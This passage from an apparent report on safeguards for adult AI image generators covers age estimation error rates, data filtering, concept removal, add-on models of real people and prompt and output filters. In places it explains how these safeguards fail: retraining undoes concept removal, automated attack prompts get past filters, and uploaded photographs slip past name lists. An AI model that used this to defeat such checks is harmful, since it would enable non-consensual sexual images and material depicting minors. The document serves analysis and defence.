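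The software is still improving. Biometric Update's *NIST biometric age estimation update show demographic, accuracy gains* reports that in NIST's update of 15 May 2026, a program from Dermalog passed the fewest minors with the pass age set at 25, at 1.7%, plus or minus one percentage point. This figure is probably for 17-year-olds, since it is close to the best result for that group in the earlier edition. A program called Onfido rejected only 6.0% of women and 12.8% of men who were old enough, among the lowest rates so far.

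Australia's Age Assurance Technology Trial tested products under conditions closer to everyday use, mostly on school pupils. It covered more than 60 technologies from 48 vendors, according to the Australian Government's *Albanese Government releases Age Assurance Technology Trial findings*. The Age Check Certification Scheme's *Age Assurance Technology Trial Part D* (2025), which covers estimating age from faces, reports an average error of 1.3 to 1.5 years for the best systems. The average error pooled across vendors was higher, at about 2.3 or 2.4 years for 17-year-olds.

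The trial also shows that face checks perform badly when a company sets the threshold at the legal age itself. At an age limit of 16, six vendors' systems together passed 73% of 15-year-olds, even after the testers excluded two vendors with consistently poor results. A system that overestimated ages as often as it underestimated them would pass fewer than half, so these systems evidently tended to overestimate 15-year-olds' ages.

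For an age limit of 18, the Age Check Certification Scheme found that wrong passes "tend to zero" at estimated ages of 21 or 22. In NIST's results, however, 1.5% of minors passed a threshold of 22 with the best program and 50% passed with the worst, in an average weighted across ages 13 to 17. The Scheme's Australian figure may hold for good products and good selfies, but a company shouldn't rely on it without testing its own product.

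Age estimation may be less accurate on a website than in the NIST tests. Hanaoka and colleagues did not test disguises, cosmetics or repeated attempts, but they found that estimates of one man's age changed considerably during a 60-second video as he talked, smiled and frowned. If a service allows unlimited attempts, more minors will eventually pass than would with a single photograph.

### Differences by sex, birthplace and skin tone

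In 30 of the 33 programs that NIST tested, girls aged 14 to 17 passed an age threshold of 25 more often than boys did. Birthplace also matters, sometimes more than sex. A program from Innovatrics passed 17% of 17-year-old girls born in East Africa but only 1.4% of those born in East Asia. An operator that knows only the overall pass rate would not notice that its check protects some girls much less than others.

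Hanaoka and colleagues use region of birth as a rough stand-in for ethnicity. They give technical reasons for not measuring skin tone and add that software may respond to many other facial features, such as the jaw or cheekbones. The Australian trial did sort people by skin tone. The average error was 2.55 years for the two lightest of six skin types, 2.60 for the middle two and 3.01 for the two darkest.

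The Age Check Certification Scheme concluded that there was no significant evidence of systemic disparity, because each group's average error was between 0.80 and 1.25 times the overall average. It adapted this standard from the four-fifths rule in US employment practice, which compares outcomes such as hiring rates. The rule fits poorly here because average error treats a 17-year-old estimated to be 14 the same as one estimated to be 20, though only the second would get into an adult site. In the same report, the organisation notes more wrong passes among people with darker skin.

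The Guardian reanalysed the trial's data and disputed the conclusion. According to Biometric Update's *Age assurance trial’s statement on bias called into question in data analysis*, the newspaper found the software less accurate for people with an Indigenous or south-east Asian background, so young people from these groups were more likely to pass as old enough. The trial's samples of some groups, including First Nations people, were too small to settle the dispute.

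### Why a user may have to look 25

The usual remedy for these errors is a buffer age. The legal limit stays at 18, but the face check passes only people whose estimated age is at least, say, 25. Everyone else has to prove their age in another way, usually with a document. Shops that sell alcohol do the same when they ask anyone who looks under 25 for identification.

Suppose 100,000 people try to enter an adult generator that uses Regula's program. 4,000 are minors, with 1,000 each aged 14, 15, 16 and 17, and the other 96,000 are adults spread evenly over the ages from 18 to 71. At a threshold of 25, the NIST rates imply that 41 of the minors pass, 24 of whom are 17. The program also fails to pass 12.6% of the adults, so about 12,100 of them have to show a document. If one in five of those adults refuses (an invented figure), the service loses about 2,400 customers.

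Raising the threshold to 28 cuts the number of minors who pass from 41 to 10 but turns away about 18,200 adults. For each additional minor stopped, about 200 more adults need a second check. At 31, the program turns away a quarter of all adults. Lowering the threshold to 22 reduces that share to 6.9% but lets more minors in.

Young adults bear nearly all of this burden. At a threshold of 25, Regula's program turns away 96% of 18-year-olds and 88% of 20-year-olds, since most of them look their age. If most of an adult generator's customers are in their early twenties, a face check would spare few of them a document check, so the service might as well ask everyone for a document. For a service with older customers, a face check at 25 backed by a document check seems a sensible compromise. Adults who are wrongly rejected can still get in by showing a document, but nobody is likely to notice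 if a child is wrongly accepted.

### OpenAI's age prediction

In October 2025, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, announced that ChatGPT would be able to write erotica for verified adults. *Sam Altman wants to ‘treat adults like adults’* (Nolan, 2025) reports that the company was building a system to predict whether a user was over 18. Critics doubted that it would work. The entrepreneur Mark Cuban argued that parents wouldn't trust OpenAI's age filters.

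OpenAI began introducing age prediction in January 2026. According to OpenAI's *Our approach to age prediction* (2026), the system considers how long an account has existed, the times of day when its owner is active, patterns of use and the user's stated age. When the system is unsure, ChatGPT applies the restrictions for under-18s, which include limits on sexual and romantic role play. An adult wrongly treated as under 18 can restore full access by taking a selfie through Persona, an identity-checking company.

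A Chinese news report, IT之家's *OpenAI为ChatGPT新增自动年龄检测，未满18岁用户将自动开启青少年模式* (2026), describes OpenAI's help page as of October. ChatGPT's age-detection system also uses the topics a person often discusses, and it can treat someone as a teenager even if they gave an adult's date of birth. Persona accepts a live selfie or an identity document.

The best-known error rate comes from The Wall Street Journal, which found that OpenAI's system had "at one point" taken about 12% of minors for adults, according to Engadget's *OpenAI's adult mode reportedly won't generate pornographic audio, images or video*. About 100 million teenagers were using ChatGPT every week. If all of them were under 18 and the rate applied evenly, the system would have treated 12 million minors as adults. Not all of them would have sought sexual conversations, and the system may have improved since. Even with a 1% error rate,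 though, it would treat a million minors as adults.

OpenAI replied that its system performed to industry standards and that no such system would ever be foolproof. It is right that none will be foolproof, but whether its system met industry standards depends on the standard. In the NIST tests, at a threshold of 25, 22 of the 33 face programs passed fewer than 12% of 17-year-olds as adults, and 17-year-olds are the hardest underage group to tell from adults. The comparison somewhat favors the face programs, because a threshold of 25 sends most young adults to a second check. Judging OpenAI's system fairly would also require knowing what share of adults it mistook for teenagers.

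The appeals process corrects only the error of treating adults as minors. Adults who lose access have a reason to complain and a quick way to do so, but a 15-year-old whom the system takes for an adult has no reason to report the mistake. Age prediction may be good enough for choosing default settings across hundreds of millions of accounts, but it would be safer to require proof of age from everyone before allowing access to adult content, including people the system already believes are adults.

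OpenAI has repeatedly postponed its planned text-only adult mode, which it first intended to launch at the start of 2026. Engadget reports that the latest delay came at the start of March, when the company said it wanted to focus on work that mattered to more users. All eight members of its advisory council on wellbeing and AI had reportedly warned against the plan, partly because minors would almost certainly find ways to access it. Constantin (2026), in *ChatGPT for Teens*, reports that in August OpenAI extended its restrictions on minors and began applying a version for teenagers to every user it can identify as under 18.

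### Legal duties and the privacy objection

The UK's Online Safety Act requires services that publish pornography to use age assurance that is "highly effective" at determining whether a user is a child. This duty has applied in full since July 2025, and the regulator, Ofcom, has said it covers generative AI tools that produce pornographic material. Ofcom can fine a company up to £18 million or 10% of its worldwide revenue, whichever is higher.

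Under Ofcom's guidance, an age check should be technically accurate, robust, reliable and fair, but there is no maximum error rate. Ofcom accepts that document checks, facial age estimation, and checks through banks or phone operators can meet the standard, and it rules out simply asking users their age. Its list doesn't include predicting age from a person's conversations with a chatbot. The list isn't exhaustive, so a company could still argue for that method, but it would struggle to call a system that missed 12% of minors highly effective. To meet the fairness criterion, a company should also know how well its face check works for girls and for people with darker skin.

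In the United States, the leading case is *Free Speech Coalition v. Paxton*, which the Supreme Court decided in June 2025. A Texas law requires commercial websites to verify visitors' ages if more than a third of their material is sexual and harmful to minors. The Court upheld the law six to three. The majority applied intermediate scrutiny, the milder of the two tests at issue in xAI's case against Minnesota, because it considered the burden on adults incidental to keeping minors out. Justice Elena Kagan argued in dissent that the law directly burdened speech adults have a right to see and should have had to pass strict scrutiny.

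A website devoted to adult images would probably exceed the one-third limit. A general-purpose chatbot with an adult mode might not, and it isn't obvious how to count pictures a generator makes privately for each user. Roughly half of US states have passed age-verification laws for pornography, so a company operating nationally has a strong reason to check ages anyway.

The main objection to these laws is that adults must give up their privacy to see lawful material. Someone who shows a passport to an adult site has to trust that nobody will link their name to what they looked at. This concern is reasonable. In October 2025, the chat service Discord said that attackers might have obtained images of about 70,000 users' identity documents, which a contractor used to review appeals about age. The danger is greater with a generator than with a video site, because a user's prompts can describe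 their sexual fantasies in detail.

Defenders of the laws reply that adults have long shown identification to buy alcohol or pornography in shops, and that a check need not leave a record. The Texas law forbids companies from keeping identifying information from a check. In the Australian trial, most vendors of facial age estimation deleted the image after producing an estimate, and two processed it entirely on the user's device. A separate company can also check the user's age and send the generator only a token confirming that the user is over 18.

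These measures answer much of the objection if companies follow them, but users can rarely verify that they do. The Australian trial does not settle the matter either. *Age Assurance Technology Trial Part A* explains that the trial could not examine privacy and security closely enough to clear all 48 participants. A law that requires age checks should therefore also require independent inspection of the companies that carry them out.

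Private age checks have a drawback for the people whom users depict, because a company that holds only anonymous tokens has less to give the police when a user uploads a neighbour's photograph. Keeping every user's passport on file would make some abusers easier to trace, but it would expose all the other users to a leak. For most services, it is better to keep the age check anonymous and put the effort into preventing sexual images of real people.

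## Limiting what the model is able to draw

A company can also try to build a model that is unable to draw the forbidden images, which would make a filter unnecessary. These images combine subjects that are lawful separately. CSAM combines children with sexual content, and a fake nude of a classmate combines her face with a nude body. Since generators can combine subjects they learned separately, the company has to keep the model from learning one of the two subjects.

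Most generators could do without nudity, but it is hard to remove. The developers of Stable Diffusion 2 left pictures that were automatically scored as explicit out of its training data, but Creţu and colleagues cite two later studies in which the model still produced explicit images. An adult generator needs nudity, so its builder has to limit which people it can draw instead, by removing children, particular people or recognisable faces in general.

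Removing all recognisable faces from the training data would ruin the product. Creţu and colleagues describe an earlier experiment in which developers trained a model without any pictures of people and then could not get it to draw a person. A model trained on blurred faces would presumably draw blurred faces, and few customers would pay for that. Removing faces also wouldn't protect anyone from a photo editor, because the user supplies the face. The realistic candidates for removal are therefore children and named people.

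### Removing children from the training data

Child-safety organisations, including Thorn, recommend that developers remove pictures of children from any training data that also contains adult sexual content. OpenAI, Meta and Google have pledged to follow the recommendations. But Creţu complains that many companies don't disclose which measures they have adopted or how well those measures work (reported in Koltermann, 2026, *Dataset Filtering Provides Only Limited Protection Against CSAM Generation in Text-to-Image Models*).

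Creţu and colleagues, who presented their study at the IEEE Symposium on Security and Privacy in 2026, tested the idea from start to finish, beginning with the detectors that have to find the children. A detector that combined image analysis with a search for child-related words in the caption found 94% of them. The best detector that used only the image found 88%, and the best that used only the caption found 59%.

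The combined detector also flagged 35% of the pictures that contained no child, so nearly two thirds of the pictures it flagged were mistakes. The most accurate detector would have taken more than 30 years to check a second collection of 34 million pictures with faces. The researchers used a faster one instead, which left about 519,000 pictures of children in the data.

They then trained models from scratch on filtered and unfiltered versions of both collections. Making CSAM would have been illegal and unethical, so they used a child wearing glasses as a harmless stand-in. Like nudity, glasses change a person's appearance and can affect whether a viewer thinks the person is a child. Human raters judged the pictures.

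If each prompt has a probability r of producing the target, the chance of at least one success in n independent prompts is 1 − (1 − r)ⁿ. Creţu and colleagues calculated how many prompts would raise this chance to 95%. It took at most 12 for the filtered models and at most 9 for the model trained on the larger collection. Koltermann puts the extra effort from filtering at up to about ten prompts, which suggests that an unfiltered model needs about two.

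Twelve prompts correspond to a success rate of 22% to 24% per prompt. Creţu and colleagues suggest that a developer might call a model secure if an attacker would need, for example, 20 years to succeed. If each picture takes five seconds, that would require a success rate of about one in 42 million.

Filtering did make the children look older. Raters put their average age at about seven and a half in pictures from the unfiltered models and about 15 in pictures from the filtered ones. This is of little help for an adult generator, because a sexual image of a 15-year-old is just as forbidden, and a figure of that age is harder to tell from the young adults the generator is supposed to draw.

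The researchers acknowledge that the experiment has limits. CSAM is more complex than a child with glasses, so it might be harder for a model to produce, and every test picture had to show a face. The researchers also trained their models on far fewer pictures than commercial developers use, which probably makes the results too optimistic, because a larger collection leaves more children in the data after filtering and makes a model better at combining what it has learned.

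### What filtering costs and when it helps

Filtering out pictures of children also removes the other things those pictures show. This is probably why filtering made mothers look older and, in the model trained on face pictures, made playgrounds harder to draw. The researchers tried detectors that made fewer false alarms, which solved some of these problems but created others. With the smaller collection, for instance, the new filter made playgrounds harder to draw, although the old one had not.

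These are serious drawbacks for a general-purpose generator, but a model used only for adult images doesn't need to draw playgrounds, and its maker might prefer that the women it draws look older. A company with a general chatbot could, if it can afford to, train a separate model for its adult mode and filter only that one.

On a hosted service, even a weak barrier can be useful when combined with others. Suppose a separate filter detects 30% of attempts to make a forbidden picture, each independently. Someone who needs two attempts has a 49% chance of going undetected, while someone who needs 12 has just over a 1% chance. Real attempts are not independent, and a persistent offender can spread them over several accounts, as Creţu and colleagues warn. They did not test filtering together with other safeguards. Still, extra attempts give a company that watches for them more chances to close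 an account.

None of this helps once people can download the model. Creţu and colleagues retrained their filtered models, which then needed at most one more prompt than an unfiltered model. Filtering made no significant difference when they trained models to depict three particular children who were absent from the original data. That comparison relied on only five raters, but it reflects the situation of an ordinary child, who would also be absent from that data.

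A better detector would not solve this. Creţu and colleagues imitated perfect filtering by using a model trained before a certain Pokémon character existed. No prompt they tried produced the character. After they trained the model further, 87 of 100 pictures showed the character wearing glasses, as requested. They concluded that filtering gives limited protection for closed models, which users can reach only through the company's service, and none for open-weight models.

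### Removing a subject from a finished model

Training a large model from scratch is expensive, so many companies start from an existing one. Concept removal alters such a model so that it no longer draws a given subject. One method, ESD, retrains the layers that connect the words of a prompt to the picture, so that the word "nudity" has almost no effect.

The general aim fits in one formula, simplified here from Li, Pang and colleagues (2025), in *PATRONUS*:

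minimise over θ: S(removed, θ) − λ · S(kept, θ)

Here θ stands for the model's adjustable numbers. S(removed, θ) measures how well the model depicts the unwanted subject when a prompt asks for it, and S(kept, θ) measures how well it depicts everything else. The training pushes the first score down and the second up. The builder chooses λ, which sets how much weight the training gives to preserving other subjects. If λ is low, the removal may damage related subjects, and if it is high, some of the unwanted subject may survive.

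Li and colleagues compared several methods of suppressing nudity, including their own, Patronus. They counted a prompt as successful if human evaluators judged at least one of five pictures unsafe.

| Model | Hand-written prompts that succeeded | Prompts from one automated attack | Prompts from another automated attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stable Diffusion 1.4, unprotected | 40% | 47% | 85% |
| Stable Diffusion 2.1, trained on filtered data | 32% | 15% | 21% |
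| ESD | 9% | 5% | 28% |
| SafeGen | 40% | 16% | 10% |
| Patronus | 3% | 3% | 1% |

ESD did much better than training-data filtering on two of the three sets of prompts and somewhat worse on the other. SafeGen, another removal method, had no effect against the hand-written prompts but worked well against the automated attacks. A company that tested SafeGen on only one set could badly misjudge it. Li and colleagues were testing competitors of their own method, so an independent comparison would be stronger evidence.

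These results are only a rough guide to removing named people. A person is in one respect easier to remove than nudity, because a name is a specific phrase and people can describe nudity in many ways. But famous people are also recognisable by their roles, so a builder who removes an actor has to consider the actor's famous characters too. Many names also belong to several people, so careless removal could affect unrelated pictures.

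A generator that makes only adult images can have strict limits, since there is no good reason for it to draw politicians or pop stars. Removing its ability to draw a few thousand of the most famous people would make it harder to create images like the sexual deepfakes of Taylor Swift that spread in 2024. A general-purpose generator would lose more legitimate uses, including political satire and illustrations for news stories, so its developer might prefer to check prompts for names instead.

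### People the model never learned

Concept removal can't protect most people, because the model contains no likeness of them to remove. The risk to a private person comes from an uploaded photograph or an add-on model, either of which supplies that likeness after the removal.

Training the model to avoid everyone who wants protection would not fix this. The builder would have to collect photographs of them all, which would itself be a serious privacy risk, and retrain the model whenever somebody new asked for protection. Comparing faces with a list while the service runs is more practical, though it also has problems.

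An experiment on Hugging Face, a website where people share AI models, suggests how many requests a list of celebrities would miss. *Unmoderated by Design* (Bouchaud and Semenzin, 2026) describes how the research group AI Forensics put its own image-editing tools on the site for a week and logged 1,081 requests without producing any pictures. The group had not advertised the tools as sexual, but 73% of the requests were sexual. Of the sexual requests, 83% were to undress or otherwise sexualise a person in the uploaded picture, and 6.7% targeted a minor.

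Only 3.6% of all requests concerned recognisable individuals. An AI model sorted most of the requests and could have overlooked minor celebrities, and some of the unknown people may have been AI-generated. Even so, perfectly removing every famous person from what the models could draw would evidently have affected few of the requests these tools received.

### How add-on models put people back

People who want a model to draw a particular person often don't have to train anything, because someone has already shared a suitable add-on. Hawkins, Russell and Mittelstadt (2025), in *Deepfakes on Demand*, counted 34,439 models tagged "Celebrity" on Civitai, a popular site for sharing image models. Four fifths of them were LoRA add-ons. Users downloaded these models almost 15 million times between November 2022, when the site opened, and the end of 2024.

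Hawkins and colleagues also looked more closely at 2,083 models of real people on Civitai and Hugging Face, 96% of which depicted women. The "Celebrity" label was broad enough to include at least one woman with fewer than 10,000 Instagram followers. None of the descriptions the researchers examined mentioned that the person had consented.

Ding and colleagues probably relied on this count when they stated that people designed tens of thousands of model variants to produce NCII. The evidence that the models were designed for that purpose is less complete than the statement suggests. Hawkins and colleagues counted models that depict real people and looked for signs of sexual intent in their tags and descriptions. Uploaders had tagged 14.5% of the "Celebrity" models "sexy" and well under 1% "nude". But Civitai prohibited sexual depictions of real people, so uploaders had a reason to be discreet.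 Nobody can say how many intimate images users made with the 15 million downloads, because they run the models on their own computers.

An add-on trained entirely on red-carpet photographs can be as harmful as one trained on pornography, because it supplies a real person's face and the model it attaches to supplies the nudity. This makes add-ons hard for a sharing site to judge one by one. A ban on all add-ons that depict real people without proof of consent is easier to apply. Hawkins and colleagues suggest that sites require such proof before they host a model.

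The uploads were also concentrated enough for enforcement to matter. Of the 2,804 people who had uploaded a "Celebrity" model, 1,397 had uploaded only one, and the other 1,407 had uploaded about 96% of the models. A moderation team could have managed to ban those 1,407 accounts, although some of the owners would have opened new ones.

Civitai seems to have enforced its rules on children more firmly. Hawkins and colleagues found no models there designed to produce photorealistic minors, and the company reported blocking 400 attempts to upload models optimised for CSAM. Users could also commission models. *A Marketplace for AI-Generated Adult Content and Deepfakes* (Ghosh, DeVerna and Menczer, 2026) found that most of the site's paid requests were for tools that steer a model towards content outside its training. Some customers asked for explicit deepfakes despite the rules.

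### What the sharing sites have changed

In May 2025, Civitai banned models that depict real people, citing new laws and pressure from payment processors, according to 404 Media's *Civitai Ban of Real People Content Deals Major Blow*. The site was losing its ability to take credit cards that same month, 404 Media's *Civitai, Site Used to Generate AI Porn, Cut Off* reports. Two months later, Tensor.Art, a similar site, "temporarily" restricted pornographic and celebrity models, also because of payment processors, according to 404 Media's *Payment Processors Are Pushing AI Porn Off Its Biggest Platforms*. Payment companies brought about these restrictions in a few weeks, after years of complaints had failed to, but their pressure also affected lawful adult content.

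The ban removed at least 50,000 models from Civitai. But people soon uploaded about 5,000 of them to Hugging Face, mostly under names that didn't indicate whom they depicted, according to 404 Media's *Hugging Face Is Hosting 5,000 Nonconsensual AI Models of Real People*. *Perpetuating Misogyny with Generative AI* (Wagner and Cetinić, 2025) points out that a ban on one site doesn't remove the copies people have already made. Similarly, when Reddit banned its main deepfake forum in 2018, many members moved to a site called MrDeepFakes, according to Ding and colleagues.

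The ban had some effect. About nine in ten of the deleted models did not turn up in that count, and those that did were harder to find. The sites could also cooperate better by sharing a list of hashes. Civitai identifies each file by its hash, a short code computed from the file's contents, so other sites could use the list to reject exact copies automatically. Altered copies would still need another check.

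Hugging Face already prohibited sexual content made without the consent of the people shown. When Transformer asked about the models in July 2025 for *Why is Hugging Face hosting tools to make deepfake porn*, the company said it was always working to identify content that broke its guidelines and invited people to report it. A year later, Bouchaud and Semenzin tested the models behind nine of the site's most prominent image-editing tools on an AI-generated picture of a woman, and seven of them undressed her. In a wider review of popular tools, only 3% had any code to check finished pictures, and none checked prompts or uploaded photographs.

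Senator Maggie Hassan then wrote to Hugging Face (Joint Economic Committee, 2026). According to her letter, the company had acknowledged a "gap" in the safeguards that some developers adopt, but had reportedly said it had no technical way to filter prompts or scan outputs across the whole platform. That may be true, since the site has 1.5 million tools, each running its own code.

The site could instead test each tool and remove those that undress people. In August, AI Forensics reported on its project page, *Unmoderated by Design* (2026), that it had built a prototype that does this automatically. Testing a tool takes far less work than watching everything its users do, and a site could start with the most popular ones. A tool might change after it passes, so the site would have to repeat the test. Hugging Face has had trouble enforcing other rules too. In November it was still hosting many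 models whose safety features people had removed, according to Stokel-Walker's *Hugging Face appears to be hosting a load of models* (2026).

A company that runs its own adult generator should keep its model's files private and refuse add-ons from users, or at least refuse any that depict a person without proof of consent. It could still train and store an add-on for a performer who wants explicit images of herself.

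### Defences built to survive retraining

Keeping models private deprives researchers and small companies of the benefits of open-weight models, so some engineers are trying to build protections that remain in place after release. Ordinary concept removal does not survive retraining. Li and colleagues found that one method, ESD, lost its effect after about two steps of retraining, and another, SafeGen, after about ten.

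In Patronus, a model's developers retrain its decoder, the part that turns the model's internal result into pixels, so that it gives an essentially blank picture when the result is sexual. A user can delete an ordinary output filter because it is a separate program, but the model can't produce a picture without a decoder. The developers also make the protection hard to undo. During training, they repeatedly simulate an attacker who retrains the model on explicit images, measure how much of its ability to draw them returns, and adjust the original model so that less returns next time. In terms of the formula above, they minimise the score for the unwanted subject after an attack as well as before it.

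Patronus resisted attackers with fewer than 2,000 training images and 500 steps of retraining. The older methods failed with 200 images and fewer than 20 steps, so Li and colleagues estimate that breaking Patronus takes ten times the data and 25 times the computation. The quality of ordinary pictures hardly dropped, and the system blocked about 1% of harmless prompts.

The case for such defences is that many abusers are not very determined. Someone who would load a ready-made tool on impulse may not spend days trying to repair a model that produces blanks. Developers can also combine Patronus with other safeguards, and it has very little downside for people generating lawful images.

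But an effort 25 times larger may still be small. Creţu and colleagues argue that a secure open-weight model should be about as hard to alter as it is to train from scratch, and Patronus is far from that. Pushed beyond its limits, it began to produce occasional unsafe pictures. A single skilled user who spent a week defeating a protection could also save hundreds of others the trouble, since the "Celebrity" models on Civitai were downloaded more than 400 times each on average. Older models without such protection remain in circulation, and a new defence will matter more once those look too dated to be worth using.

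A more basic problem for an adult generator is that Patronus blocks all sexual content. A builder would have to adapt it to block something else. Children are the obvious choice, but the developers trained Patronus to separate pornography from ordinary pictures, which look very different. Separating a nude figure of 17 from one of 19 is much harder, and a decoder that did this badly would either blank out many young adults or let minors through.

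Adapting it to protect real people would be harder still, since the decoder would have to recognise that a face absent from its training data belonged to someone who had not consented. A developer might instead try to make the model resist learning new faces. That would protect private individuals as well as celebrities, but it would also stop performers from adding their own faces, and it would not stop the model from editing a photograph that a user uploads.

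## Screening prompts and uploaded photographs

A company that runs its model on its own computers can check every request before the model generates an image, and every image before the user receives it. OpenAI's *ChatGPT Images 2.5 System Card* describes a series of such checks. OpenAI tries to block all sexual images, which is easier than the filtering an adult generator would need, but the steps are much the same.

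### The path of a request

Suppose a user uploads a holiday photograph of a woman and asks for a picture of her undressed. A language model processes the prompt and can refuse it before the company spends money generating an image. If the request passes, a separate monitoring program checks the prompt and the photograph. The program also checks the finished image, then blocks it or shows it to the user.

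Each check uses different evidence. The prompt may contain a name or mention that the woman to be depicted is a colleague, but a prompt check cannot show what the model will draw. In *When Guidance Becomes a Guard* (2026), a text classifier gets exactly the same scores with old and new generators because it reads only the prompt.

The uploaded photograph is usually the best evidence that a real person is involved. But a holiday snapshot is harmless on its own, and an adult mode permits a request for a nude woman, so a program can detect the problem only by analyzing the photograph and prompt together. OpenAI lists this combined analysis for ChatGPT Images 2.5 but did not list it for the previous version.

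Only the output check examines what the model drew, such as nudity that nobody asked for or a figure who looks younger than the prompt said. Since a finished picture doesn't show whether the person in it is real, the service has to give this check the evidence from the prompt and any uploaded photographs.

For its video generator Sora 2, OpenAI also checks frames of the finished video and transcripts of the audio. A transcript contains the words but not the voice, so it would not reveal that an explicit recording imitates a real person.

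The service can then refuse the request, alter it or deliver the picture. OpenAI trained the "thinking" mode of ChatGPT Images 2.0, which reasons before it draws, to turn forbidden requests into acceptable ones. An adult generator could respond to an actress's name by drawing an invented woman and telling the user about the substitution. If the request includes a photograph of a real person, refusing is safer, because a toned-down edit can still be degrading.

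### Why lists of names catch only celebrities

The simplest prompt check compares the prompt's words with a list. *T2I-RiskyPrompt* (2025) describes one such filter, which looks for 202 political figures, 198 cartoon characters, 440 logos and 21 terms for explicit pornography.

Name lists work fairly well for celebrities, because anyone a model can draw from a name alone is famous enough for a company to list. They do little for private people. Even a list of everyone in the country would stop very little of this abuse, because a user who uploads someone's photograph doesn't need to type her name.

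Private people make up a large share of the targets. In *From Celebrities to Anyone*, Cui, Wu and Zhang (2026) collected 24,105 AI-made sexual images and videos from a board on the anonymous forum 4chan, where users ask others to make them. They found that 55.8% showed people who were not celebrities, compared with 4.7% in earlier studies. Part of this difference may come from the choice of site, since earlier researchers studied MrDeepFakes, which allowed only celebrities. The program that sorted the targets was also right only 88% of the time in a test. But Cui and colleagues counted anyone with more than 10,000 followers on one platform as a celebrity, so a typical list of celebrities would also miss many of the people they put in that group.

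A list of names also cannot be used to distinguish people who share one. Michael Jordan is the name of a basketball player, a well-known computer scientist and many other men. Blocking the name in a general-purpose generator will annoy some innocent users, but blocking it in an adult mode does little harm, because an invented figure can have any name. An adult service could refuse every prompt that contains a full name, and then it would not need a list.

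Prompts that describe a real person without naming them are harder to screen. A prompt can identify someone by their office or best-known role, and a generator that has learned the connection may draw their face. A list of names misses these prompts because it only matches text. A language model can often work out who is meant, which is a good reason to use one for the prompt check, as OpenAI does. Some cases will still be borderline, because a description of an invented woman can fit a famous one by chance.

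### How much the filters miss

OpenAI's *ChatGPT Images 2.0 System Card* (2026) reports a test that used prompts designed to produce all kinds of forbidden images, including violent and sexual ones. For each forbidden image the model produced, OpenAI recorded which checks would have caught it.

| | Standard mode | Thinking mode |
|---|---|---|
| Images generated | 3,112 | 6,944 |
| Forbidden images among them | 685 (22.0%) | 464 (6.7%) |
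| Caught by the image check | 87.3% | 76.9% |
| Caught by the prompt check | 77.2% | 47.8% |
| Caught by at least one check | 96.1% | 87.5% |
| Missed by both | 3.9% | 12.5% |

The filters did worse in thinking mode, but users would have received forbidden images about equally often, in 0.87% of attempts in standard mode and 0.84% in thinking mode. The filters probably did worse because the thinking model had already made the easier cases harmless, which left them with the difficult ones.

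The results also support using two checks. If the checks in standard mode failed independently, both would miss about 2.9% of the forbidden images (0.127 × 0.228). Both actually missed 3.9%, which is not much higher, so the prompt check caught many of the images that the image check missed.

In a later test with sexual prompts, the two versions of ChatGPT Images 2.5 showed the user a forbidden image 0.52% and 1.04% of the time, compared with 2.07% for ChatGPT Images 2.0. These percentages are consistent with one, two and four failures in 193 prompts, which would be too few failures to rank the systems. OpenAI found no statistically significant difference between them.

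An adult generator would probably not match these rates. Only 10% to 15% of the sexual prompts led to a harmless picture, and the filters blocked nearly all the rest. An adult generator would have to deliver many of the pictures these filters blocked, so it could not block all nudity. It would have to determine whether the person shown was real, and OpenAI's figures don't measure how well its filters could do that.

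Neither of these system cards gives the share of acceptable requests that the filters block. OpenAI (2025) did report this figure for the image generator built into GPT-4o. In one test, the filters alone kept the output safe 96.9% of the time and wrongly refused 10.1% of acceptable requests. When the chatbot could also refuse requests, the share of safe outputs rose by 0.6 percentage points to 97.5%, but wrong refusals rose by 6.9 points to 17.0%.

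The filters around open-weight models can be far weaker. *CuRSE-Bench* (2026) tested five generators, each with a prompt filter and an image filter, using unsafe prompts, not specifically sexual ones. On average, 96.3% of the prompts whose meaning depended on knowledge of a particular culture got past both filters, as did 88% of the comparison prompts, which contained more obvious clues.

Prompts are even harder to screen for newer generators, because many of them combine image generation with a language model and so understand indirect requests better. *When Understanding Becomes a Risk* (Leng, Chu and colleagues, 2026) compared five models of this type with two versions of Stable Diffusion 3.5. With long, descriptive prompts, 61% of the pictures from Janus Pro, one of the newer models, were unsafe, compared with 28% and 20% for the two versions of Stable Diffusion.

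The older design was safer partly because it was worse at turning prompts into pictures. One version of Stable Diffusion produced garbled pictures from 80% of a sample of complicated prompts, and it did almost as badly when the researchers replaced the unsafe words with harmless ones. Neither version of the older design produced any unsafe pictures from Chinese prompts, while three of the newer models did so 18% to 24% of the time. A company that switches to a more capable model should therefore retest its filters, even if it has not changed them.

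Leng and colleagues then added an output filter, which reduced the share of Janus Pro's pictures that were unsafe from 61% to 44%. Some of the remaining unsafe pictures may have been violent or hateful, which a filter for sexual content would probably miss.

The choice of classifier also matters. On 400 pictures labelled by people, Stable Diffusion's safety checker agreed with the labels 59.0% of the time, while the best of the three classifiers that Leng and colleagues compared agreed 89.2%. False alarms can also be common. *VisualErase* (2026) reports that NudeNet, a popular nudity detector, flagged 36 of 118 pictures although none showed recognisable explicit anatomy. It could flag covered people, male torsos and even armour. Careful checking also takes a lot of computing power, and OpenAI has devoted up to 16% of the total in some launches to safety reasoning.

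### Four rules for uploaded photographs

The most important decision about inputs is whether to accept photographs of people at all.

A company can accept all photographs and rely on its filters. *Introducing 4o Image Generation* (2025) describes OpenAI's use of this approach, with stricter limits on nudity for requests involving pictures of real people. This is reasonable for a service that can forbid nudity in every edit of a person. An adult generator that allows such edits has to guess whether the person agreed, and a wrong guess can produce a sexual image of someone who didn't. Even if it matched OpenAI's best miss rate of 0.52%, a service that received 100,000 requests a month to undress real people would fulfill about 520 of them.

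Another rule is that adult mode refuses every uploaded photograph of a person. This makes the software's task easier, because it only has to detect that a person is present. The rule targets the most common kind of request in AI Forensics' experiment on Hugging Face. A detector will still miss some people, especially if only part of the body is visible. The rule also prevents performers from using their own photographs, and it blocks realistic pictures of invented people, which the detector can't distinguish from photographs of real ones.

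The company could make an exception for pictures its own system generated. This would let users change the lighting or pose of an invented character without letting them upload photographs of real people. It would not help performers who want to use photographs of themselves.

Accepting photographs only with proof of consent is the only one of these rules that serves performers and still excludes people who have not agreed. The rule depends on verifying that the person consenting is the person in the photograph, and a group photograph would need consent from everyone the edit sexualises.

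A sensible adult service could combine these rules by refusing photographs of people by default, allowing edits of images it generated, and accepting other photographs only from people who have proved their consent. Accepting every upload and relying on filters is hard to justify when much safer options exist, and a European regulator might well ask why a company had chosen to do so.

### Recognising the system's own pictures

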